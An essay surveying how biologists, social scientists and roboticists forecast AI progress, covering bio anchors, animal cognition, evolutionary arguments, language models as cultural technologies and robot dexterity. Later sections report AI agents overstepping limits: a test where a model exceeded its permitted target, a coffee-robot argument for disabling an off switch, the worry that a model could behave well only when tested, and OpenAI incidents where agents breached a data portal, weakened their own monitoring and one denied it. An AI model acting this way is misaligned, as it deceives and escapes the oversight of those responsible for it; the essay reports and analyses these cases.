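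Earlier forecasters, such as Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected AGI roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap. They left out most of the computation needed to find the program. Ajeya Cotra tried to include it in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She asked how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a model that could make the world economy grow ten times faster. Filan (2021) interviewed her about the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

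Her simplest anchor treats growing up as a training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 by adulthood. At the other extreme she counted the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm. Between these she placed estimates for training a neural network of roughly brain size. Their cost depends on the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Epoch AI summarises her medians and the weight she gave each:

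| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

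The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. She then projected when a developer could afford the computation and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

AI developers passed the raw lifetime figure years ago. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, or about a thousand lifetimes, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). PaLM could not do an office worker's job, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. Cotra had expected this and gave the lifetime anchor little weight, because machine learning systems had always needed longer than people to learn a task and because she thought someone would already have built a transformative model if so little computation were enough.

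Carlsmith's estimate is of the computation needed to run a brain-like program, assuming somebody has found one, so PaLM's failure does not refute it. GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of languages and most of published mathematics, which no person does, so using a thousand lifetimes of computation does not make it a thousand times less efficient than a brain. Even among machines, computation is an unreliable guide to ability. GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations.

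In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander traced the largest error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which had little to do with biology. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. With the growth in hardware and spending included, the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. A later version of her model, using the corrected rates, gives a date of 2030.

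At these rates, the neuroscience also matters little to the date. With 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years, so the whole range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second shifts the date by about seven years. With 10.7-fold growth, it shifts the date by about four. Settling where the brain falls in that range would improve the forecast less than measuring algorithmic progress properly.

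The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that the method could not work, because nobody knew how the brain's use of computation related to a machine's. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends him with an example. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the answer. The number of nematodes that ever lived looks like such a guess. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result. He is right about the arithmetic, but if those anchors barely affect the result, the forecast's partial success is no evidence for them.

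Cotra's allowance for human engineering has a similar weakness. She assumed that machines were a few hundred times less efficient than brains, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, pointed out in a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that most of these comparisons would have given much the same figure twenty years earlier or later. Although they draw on real knowledge of kidneys and leaves, they provide almost no information about machine learning in 2020.

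### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Biologists who study animal minds mostly reject the idea, suggested by talk of "human-level" AI, that intelligence is a single scale with worms at the bottom and people near the top. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* (2016), describes Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides more than 20,000 pine nuts each autumn and recovers most of them. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa found that a young chimpanzee was better than university students at remembering the positions of numerals flashed for a fifth of a second. Students who later practised the task did about as well as the chimpanzee, so the comparison depended on training.

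AI systems have uneven abilities too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecast of the year in which AI "reaches human level" is therefore vague, because a system may surpass people at proofs long before it surpasses them at managing a project.

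A machine could exceed people at every task that matters to an employer or an army even if no single scale could rank their intelligence, so the lack of such a scale does not mean that AI has a ceiling. Abilities also tend to rise together. In *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed evidence that individual mice and primates that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

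### Built-in structure

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring they are born with. A foal walks within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Neither has had time to learn from millions of examples, as an artificial network does.

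Zador calculates that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, so it holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 connections. Specifying which of 10^11 neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. DNA must therefore encode compact rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks that these rules explain why animals learn so quickly and that AI researchers should look for something similar.

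Zador's calculation is sound, and current systems fit his diagnosis in one respect, because developers train them on far more words than any child hears. But systems with little built-in knowledge have still learned to write software and prove theorems, because developers made up for the missing structure with data and computation. Zador's argument therefore implies that machines will learn inefficiently, but not that there is a limit to what they can learn. He also suggested that training a network is best compared with evolution and individual learning combined, which makes the long training less surprising. His argument is stronger for skills such as a squirrel's movement through a tree, for which developers have no training data comparable to the internet.

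### Bodies, metabolism and consciousness

Other biologists consider a living body essential to general intelligence. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that a system that only runs algorithms cannot achieve AGI. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some things matter to it, and this lets it notice new uses for the objects around it. Nobody can list all those uses in advance. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. A person would see that the block's sharp corners could crack a shell, but the robot, they argue, can only recombine the categories its programmers gave it.

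Language models have weakened this argument, because nobody writes their categories by hand. The test ARC-AGI-3, which comes close to the coconut problem, is a set of small computer games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent. Roli and his co-authors could answer that each game permits only a few kinds of move and that a designer chose the goal, whereas an organism faces an open world. That answer describes the test fairly, but it limits their claim to open-ended settings. The success of systems without bodies in research mathematics is also hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence in general requires a metabolism.

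Metabolism has a more plausible role in explaining consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on the processes by which living things keep themselves alive. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, and thinks people confuse the two because humans have both. If Seth is right, a system could design drugs or break into a power station's network without feeling anything. His theory is therefore relevant to what people might owe machines, but forecasts of AI capability or danger do not depend on it.

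### Would machines want power?

In 2019 Zador and Yann LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people associate intelligence with domination because humans are social primates, whose ancestors competed for rank, food and mates. Natural selection gave humans the drive to dominate and, separately, the intelligence to act on it. Zador and LeCun argued that machines, which have no such history, will not have this drive unless somebody builds it into them. They did worry, however, about people using AI as a weapon.

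Biologists can vouch for the premise, but the conclusion also assumes that selection for survival is the only source of such behaviour. In an online debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that power is useful for almost any goal. He argued that even a robot that cares only about fetching coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. This was a dispute about engineering, where Zador's knowledge of brains gave him no advantage. Language models could also acquire human motives without evolving, by learning from text that humans wrote.

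OpenAI has tested a mild form of the behaviour. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the trials. Sol had no ancestors that fought for rank, so systems can overstep limits without an evolved drive. Astra's result supports LeCun's view that developers can correct such faults, at least those they know how to test for.

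### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems may come to evolve by natural selection. His *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and firms adopt some more widely than others. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to favour systems that act with less supervision and hold on to resources. Over many generations, he argues, "selfish" systems would spread. Biologists use the word for traits that spread at others' expense, without implying any feelings.

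An equation by the population geneticist George Price (1970) helps to locate the dispute. It gives the change in the average value of a trait z over one generation, where w is the number of copies each individual leaves and bars mark averages:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The equation's first term is selection, and the second is any change that occurs during copying. Suppose one AI system oversteps its instructions in 10 percent of tasks and another in 30 percent, and firms copy the second twice as often. Selection alone raises the average from 20 to 23.3 percent. If developers also halve the rate in each successor, the average falls to 11.7 percent. Hendrycks in effect assumes that selection will have the larger effect. The equation holds for anything that is copied, but it does not determine which term is larger in the AI industry.

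In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people will control both terms. They compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders with foresight choose the parents. The best-known example is an experiment that the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, breeding the tamest silver foxes of each generation. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that by the tenth generation 18 percent of the pups eagerly sought human contact. This intense selection produced docility. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems which "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, would be dangerous.

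Their comparison fits the present industry better than Hendrycks's, because companies decide which models to train and sell, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Breeders also produced fighting dogs because some buyers wanted them, and armies will not choose AI systems for gentleness alone. In addition, breeders can select only for behaviour they observe. Unlike a fox, a capable AI system might work out that someone is testing it and behave well for that reason.

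Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, evolutionary biologists in Germany and France, consider a different outcome in *Could Humans and AI Become a New Evolutionary Individual?* (2025). They suggest that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on the combination. Independent organisms have sometimes merged into a single unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, the mitochondria that supply human cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell. Rainey has studied the early stages of such transitions in laboratory bacteria, so he has contributory expertise in the mechanism.

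They present the idea as speculative. Selection can act on a combination only if its parts are inherited together, and this condition looks especially hard to meet. Mitochondria pass from mother to child in the egg, but a child's AI system comes from a company that supplies the same model to strangers and replaces it within months. Human generations are also far too long for such a process to affect forecasts about the next few decades.

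### Biological knowledge and biological analogy

Biologists have first-hand knowledge of synapse counts, firing rates, the information capacity of the genome, the abilities of animals and the effects of selective breeding. Zador's calculation and the claim that human ambition has an evolutionary origin are both based on this knowledge. Carlsmith's estimate is only partly based on it, because neuroscientists disagree about how much computation a synapse represents.

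The inferences that matter most to a forecast depend on more than biology. Whether training must repeat the work of evolution is a question about learning algorithms, and whether AI companies resemble fox breeders depends on their customers, competitors and regulators. A biologist can explain what domestication requires and notice when someone misuses the comparison, but has no special knowledge of whether the AI industry meets those requirements. Most of the people who have used these analogies, including Cotra, Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, are not biologists.

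## Cognitive and social scientists: language models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, argues that print and markets are better comparisons for a language model than a new kind of mind. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, wrote it with Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn; Cosma Shalizi, a statistician; and James Evans, a sociologist. Estimates of how close machines are to a human brain assume that a brain is the right comparison, which the four scholars reject.

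Their argument starts with how much people learn from one another. Language, writing, print, libraries and internet search are cultural technologies because each made it easier to use what others had found out. Societies also depend on social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections. These reduce what millions of people know and want to something simple enough to act on, such as a price, an official statistic or an election result, and discard most of the detail.

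A language model gives people access to what others have written and compresses those writings into a form that users can rework, for example by turning a plain argument into verse. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants, and on the ratings that workers gave the model's answers.

The last step of the argument is to contrast models with people, who act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it when new evidence arrives, and invent new goals. According to Farrell and colleagues, large models only sample likely text and have no conception of truth, and making them larger will not change this. Shalizi (2025) wrote more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about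 card catalogues "going feral".

Cheaper printing helped to spread the ideas behind the French Revolution, and Farrell and colleagues think that such comparisons should raise expectations of AI's effects. They concede that an artificial system could in principle seek truth as people do, since brains manage it, but they treat such systems as a separate, hypothetical subject. For existing systems, they want social scientists to work with computer scientists on questions that earlier technologies also raised, such as whether models will make culture more uniform, how writers and the companies that distribute their work will divide the income, and which institutions will limit the damage, as libel law did for print. This framing favours their own disciplines, so it needs independent evidence.

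### Prices and other coarse-grainings

Farrell and Shalizi have since developed the comparison with markets, using the work of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who was also a founder of AI. Simon thought that people cannot process enough information to manage a complex world by themselves, so they build institutions that do some of the processing. Farrell's essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes his description of bureaucracies and firms as "vast distributed computers". Simon had once used a group of people as a computer. In January 1956, he and Allen Newell had written Logic Theorist, an early AI program, but their computer had not arrived, so they gave Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students a card each with one part of the program. By following the cards, the group proved theorems.

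A coarse-graining is a simplified description that keeps some features of a system and discards the rest. A price is one example. If frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee harvest, the price rises, and a café owner in Oslo buys less coffee without hearing about the frost. The price is all she needs for her decision, but she could not infer the frost from it, because a port strike or a fashion for iced coffee might have raised it just as much. Some facts, such as the harm from untaxed carbon emissions, never affect the price.

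A language model is a coarse summary of the text it was trained on. Developers train it to perform well on average, so it tends to be more accurate on what is common in that text than on what is rare or new. If a ministry uses a model to summarise ten thousand letters from the public, the summary will probably get the frequent complaints right but may miss the one letter that reports a previously unknown fault.

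The idea helps predict where models will make mistakes, but it doesn't distinguish a technology from a mind. A doctor's memory of medical school is also a selective, compressed version of what other people wrote, and she too is less reliable on rare diseases. The case against treating models as minds therefore depends on the other claim, that people, unlike models, test their ideas against the world. Gopnik's research group had already run experiments on this.

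### Children, adults and models

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, expected language models to be good at imitation, which extends what people already know, and worse at innovation, which requires going beyond it. In one task, participants chose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The teapot works because one can trace around its base. In a separate question, participants chose the object that "goes best" with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five models. They gave each model every problem six times, once for each possible order of the options.

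| Participants | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the useful object (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (early version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The results support the prediction only weakly. GPT-4 scored nine points below the children on innovation, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain the gap. The three OpenAI models scored 9, 59 and 76 percent, from oldest to newest, a trend that would have led a forecaster to expect the next model to catch up with the children.

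The second task used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks, called blickets, on it. Because the machine and the word are invented, participants cannot rely on what they have heard from others. Any one blicket is enough under the easier rule, but the harder rule requires two at once. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five experiment with a virtual detector at a science museum. The children kept testing for minutes after first lighting it, and about two-thirds tried the same blocks in different orders. Among children who had seen demonstrations of both rules, 71 percent gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32 percent of the others. The children's answers were better than guesses but far from perfect.

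Yiu and colleagues reported that language models could not infer the rule from such evidence, but the data behind this claim were more mixed. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM written descriptions of the tests. When the descriptions covered both rules, the models named the correct one in five of six trials, although GPT-3 often listed too many blocks as blickets. The museum study had not asked children to name the rule, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer from them, so the models' answers could not be compared directly with children's. Another Google model, LaMDA, did worse. Causal reasoning was its weakest area in *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), which suggested that such learning may require exploring the real world and cannot come from language alone.

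Results from newer models have overturned much of this. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik also co-wrote, repeated the task with four objects and let participants choose their own tests. On the harder rule, GPT-5 identified both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 trials (92 percent), while adults did so in 34 of 51 (67 percent). Performance varied widely between models, and DeepSeek's chat model succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials.

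GPT-5 also experimented about as efficiently as people. Four objects and two rules allow 2^5 = 32 explanations. A yes-or-no test can at best halve that number on average, so an ideal experimenter who knew both rules would need about five tests. Successful adults averaged 11.2 tests and GPT-5 averaged 10.4; the study did not test children. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still fall short of the "top" humans, but they selected those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have been more accurate.

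One of their results does support Gopnik's view of learning. Some participants planned tests but then saw the outcomes of someone else's tests instead. Only 12 percent of this group identified the right objects under the harder rule, compared with 45 percent of people who only watched another person's tests and 69 percent of those who ran their own. People evidently learn a great deal from seeing the results of actions they chose themselves. A model can learn this way if it is connected to the detector, but not if it only reads a fixed body of text.

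It is harder to abandon a belief that has been working. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the company Amigo AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model solved every standard trial when told about the two possible rules. The researchers then changed the rule partway through without warning. In 110 such trials without extra software, the model saw evidence of the change before answering in 81, and it found the new rule in 79 of those. Accuracy was lower, at around 75 percent, when the correct blocks lit the machine only 70 percent of the time.

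The retests are weak evidence about how a model would choose what to investigate in a kitchen or a forest, because they offered only a handful of objects and a short list of actions. Gopnik's side could also reply that the models' training data described such experiments. Yiu and colleagues found that some models' answers even cited the group's own blicket papers, and although Samiei's team renamed the objects "nexioms", the puzzle kept its structure. This objection is weaker, because children also learn from teachers to change one thing at a time, and that doesn't make their experiments less real.

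### Libraries, librarians and training on outcomes

In 2024 the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. The sentences in a library have meaning because their authors meant something by them. Models produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argued that models can still be like libraries, since a new sentence can take its meaning from people's earlier use of the words.

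New names are more of a problem. Suppose a model finds an unreported fault in a program, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and uses the name in later messages. No person has used that name for that fault, so earlier human usage cannot explain what it refers to. If a librarian had coined the name, it would refer to the fault because she intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald suggested that models might have intentions too, on the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. People who reject that view can answer that the name refers to nothing until a human reader adopts it.

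A more practical objection is that training has changed. Shalizi describes language models as statistical models fitted to reproduce the distribution of text in their training data. This is accurate for the first stage of training, but models later practice on problems with checkable answers, a form of reinforcement learning. The training signal in this stage is no longer human text, and the model can acquire methods that nobody wrote down. Yiu and colleagues said in 2023 that reinforcement learning systems come closer to truth-seeking, although the ones they had tested were very limited. By their own criterion, a language model trained this way is a hybrid. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 also count against a strict division between imitation and innovation, however much they owe to earlier mathematicians' methods.

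The account of Farrell and colleagues is more accurate for subjects like history and housing policy than for programming or mathematics. In programming and mathematics, software can often check an answer, so training on outcomes can take a model beyond its sources. No such test exists for whether a history book is fair or a housing policy is wise, and developers still depend on human writing and human ratings for those questions.

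### When the technology acts

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, call the software that turns a language model into an agent its "harness". All they require of an agent is that it acts, observes the effects and adapts to them, so the term implies nothing about consciousness or desire.

Shalizi denies that language models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. That may be true of a model on its own. But a thermostat has a goal only in that it compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference. A coding agent does much the same when it edits a program until its tests pass. The card catalogue is therefore a reasonable comparison for the model but a poor one for the model and harness together, which can now work for days on a single problem.

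Agents sometimes go beyond what their users asked for. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June (Fortune, October 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In two further cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, October 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

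These cases are good evidence that agents can take consequential steps that nobody requested, but not of how often this happens, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the count of 19 comes without a total number of tasks. The cases also don't establish that the agents wanted anything for themselves, because an agent that treats a security barrier as one more obstacle to its assigned task would behave the same way.

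Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets and bureaucracies also gives a reason to take such cases seriously. Markets and bureaucracies have no minds, yet they do things that none of their members intended. Farrell and colleagues mention the 2008 financial crisis, which built up in the housing market while central banks watched a few other variables. Farrell's essay describes markets and bureaucracies as "monstrous and often faithless servants" with a drive to expand. Shalizi's joke about feral catalogues relies on the most passive of the available comparisons. If mindless systems can escape their makers' control, then showing that AI has no mind does not show that people will be able to control it.

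Most of the social analysis still holds if the systems are both cultural technologies and agents. An agent that spends a week negotiating with a firm's suppliers still relies on recorded human practice, and its use still changes who earns what and who can contest a decision. Historians of print and scholars of bureaucracy know a great deal about such changes, but they have no special knowledge of whether an agent will stay within its permissions. The people who test and secure these systems have the relevant expertise on that question. The claim that talk of intelligent agents is "fundamentally misconceived" does not fit the agents of 2026, though it was defensible for the chatbots of 2023.

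One of the four original authors has moved towards this combined view. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, still call AI a cultural and social technology, but they also describe the model as "a new actor" that is rewriting the culture it summarises. They see this as a problem for their own forecasts. Researchers have used a model trained on older text to predict which arguments political partisans would make in a later crisis. Such predictions work less well once similar models write many of the arguments, because the models are then part of the culture they are used to predict.

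Social scientists have also made few predictions that anyone could score. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether AI will make culture more uniform or more varied, and give reasons for both. Farrell argues that computer scientists cannot really answer what happens next, but adds that the social sciences "aren't anywhere near ready to do the job".

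## Roboticists: why physical work is harder to automate

Roboticists have made dated forecasts, mostly about how long physical work will stay hard to automate. They start from Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that machines do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things a small child can do, such as picking up a toy. Moravec explained this by evolution. Natural selection refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how much their brains are doing, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like effort.

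Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless are often hard for machines, describes the past better than it predicts the future. Recognising faces and understanding speech are effortless for people, and computers learned to do both once they had enough examples. Anyone who expects manual work to stay hard to automate therefore needs reasons specific to manual work.

### What makes hands difficult

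Ken Goldberg, who studies robot grasping at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an empty cracker wrapper as an example of an object that robots struggle to handle, in Automated's podcast interview *Ken Goldberg* (2025). Cameras and depth sensors often miss the wrapper because it is transparent. A person sees at once that it is empty and safe to crush, but a robot detects an odd shape of unknown strength. Contact is also difficult, because friction depends on microscopic features of a surface and soft objects change shape under pressure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

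People handle objects largely by touch. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, describes a Swedish experiment in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and no laboratory has built a robot hand with comparable sensing.

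How reliable a robot must be depends on where it works. Robots from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, have sorted more than 100 million packages in what he counts as 22 robot-years, or roughly 500 an hour per robot. Each robot drops a package a few times an hour, so it fails less than 1 percent of the time. A warehouse can tolerate that because someone picks up the fallen packages. The same failure rate would be expensive in a factory handling silicon wafers worth tens of thousands of dollars each, and dangerous in a home where the robot carries hot soup to someone with dementia.

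Safety rules add to the cost. Fast industrial robots have powerful motors, so American factories must keep them behind barriers or light beams that detect anyone who comes close. These robots also have a button that cuts the power, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on somebody. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making humanoids lighter, but a light robot cannot support an old person getting out of bed.

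Engineers also cannot make robots cheaper by shrinking the parts, as they did with computers, because a robot must still lift full-sized objects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that smaller machines might eventually cut prices fourfold at most. Bank of America forecasts a drop within that limit, with the parts for a Chinese humanoid falling from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

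### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He closed several more of the predictions that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

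| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo, the largest service, was in five at the end of 2025 |
| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
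| Electric cars reach 30 percent of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5 percent in 2025 |
| A robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one kind |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both operators had paused flights |

The number of correct entries makes the record look more impressive than it is. A "no earlier than" forecast counts as correct even if the event never happens, so it can only fail by being too pessimistic. Brooks gets credit for his electric car forecast although he expected much faster growth than occurred. The forecast for the flights also set a latest date, and it failed.

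The San Francisco taxi is the clearest case where Brooks was too pessimistic, by eight years. He replies that companies had promised cars that needed no human help, while Waymo's cars rely on remote staff when the software can't confidently decide what to do. A power cut in December 2025 supports his point. Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day and often requested human confirmation that it was safe to proceed. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. But passengers can ride across the city with nobody at the wheel, which is most of what Brooks thought would take until 2032. His objection matters more for the cost of the service, which depends on how many cars one remote worker can handle.

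Car and technology executives did much worse. In 2017, Brooks collected 20 of their forecasts about self-driving cars. By January 2026, the dates of 18 had passed, and none had come true. This comparison is better evidence for his judgment than his own list, because the executives forecast the same technology at the same time.

### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks's current dispute is with the makers of humanoid robots. In September 2025, two of them, Tesla and Figure, planned to train their robots by showing a learning system large amounts of video of people doing chores. Brooks argued that this would not produce dexterity, and he based his argument on earlier successes of machine learning. Engineers processed the raw signals for the systems that learned speech, images and language. They divided sound into frequency bands, built networks that look for the same pattern everywhere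 in a picture, and cut text into pieces of words. Much of this processing came from older technologies for transmitting speech and pictures, so engineers already knew that it preserved what a listener or viewer needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record and replay touch.

Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they are teaching the wrong thing, because their systems learn which action to take given the current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

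The earlier successes are some evidence that the next one will need the same kind of preparation, but they don't prove it. The match experiment supports only a weaker conclusion than his. The woman still lit the match, although she had feeling in the rest of her hand, and a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed could still be worth buying if it worked all night.

Newer results count against the strongest version of his view. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* describes a system that first learned from 20,854 hours of human video and then controlled a robot hand with 22 joints. Its success rate was 54 percent higher than without the video, so video does contain useful information about how to move fingers. But video alone was not enough, as the developers also used matched recordings of people and robots and a few demonstrations of each task.

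A forecast by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson failed sooner. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson set robots a series of household challenges, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He argued that folding laundry suits current methods unusually well, because a robot can fold a towel by opening and closing its grippers, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch. He expected the challenges to last for years, but *Scientific American* reported that a San Francisco company's robot began meeting them within months. Completing a task for a demonstration is much easier than doing it every day in strangers' homes, but Holson still underestimated the pace, even though he had set the tasks himself and knew the methods well.

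### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg has tried to measure the shortage of data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, compares what robots have to learn from with what language models had. His interview with Automated supplies the inputs:

1. The company Physical Intelligence had people steer robots by remote control for 10,000 hours, recording video and the position of every motor. Goldberg counts this as one year.
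2. A person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read the training data of Qwen, a large Chinese model that handles text and images.
3. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000 years, which he rounds to 100,000.
4. Developers collect about one year of robot data per year, so catching up would take 100,000 years.

The headline figure depends almost entirely on the fourth step, which Goldberg states as an assumption about "current data-collection rates". If developers collect one year of data in the first year and multiply the rate by g every year, they have (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1) years of data after n years. The table shows how long they would need to reach Goldberg's target and one a thousand times smaller.

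| Growth in collection | To reach 100,000 years of data | To reach 100 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 100 years |
| Doubles every year | 17 years | 7 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 6 years | 3 years |

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, supports the smaller target because he prefers to compare robot data with the data developers use to train models on images and text together. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* reports that he puts that gap at a factor of 10 to 100. Goldberg thinks robots may need more data than language models, because they must coordinate the movements of many joints rather than produce a string of words. Nobody knows which of them is right, but with collection doubling every year, their thousandfold disagreement changes the estimated wait for enough data by only ten years.

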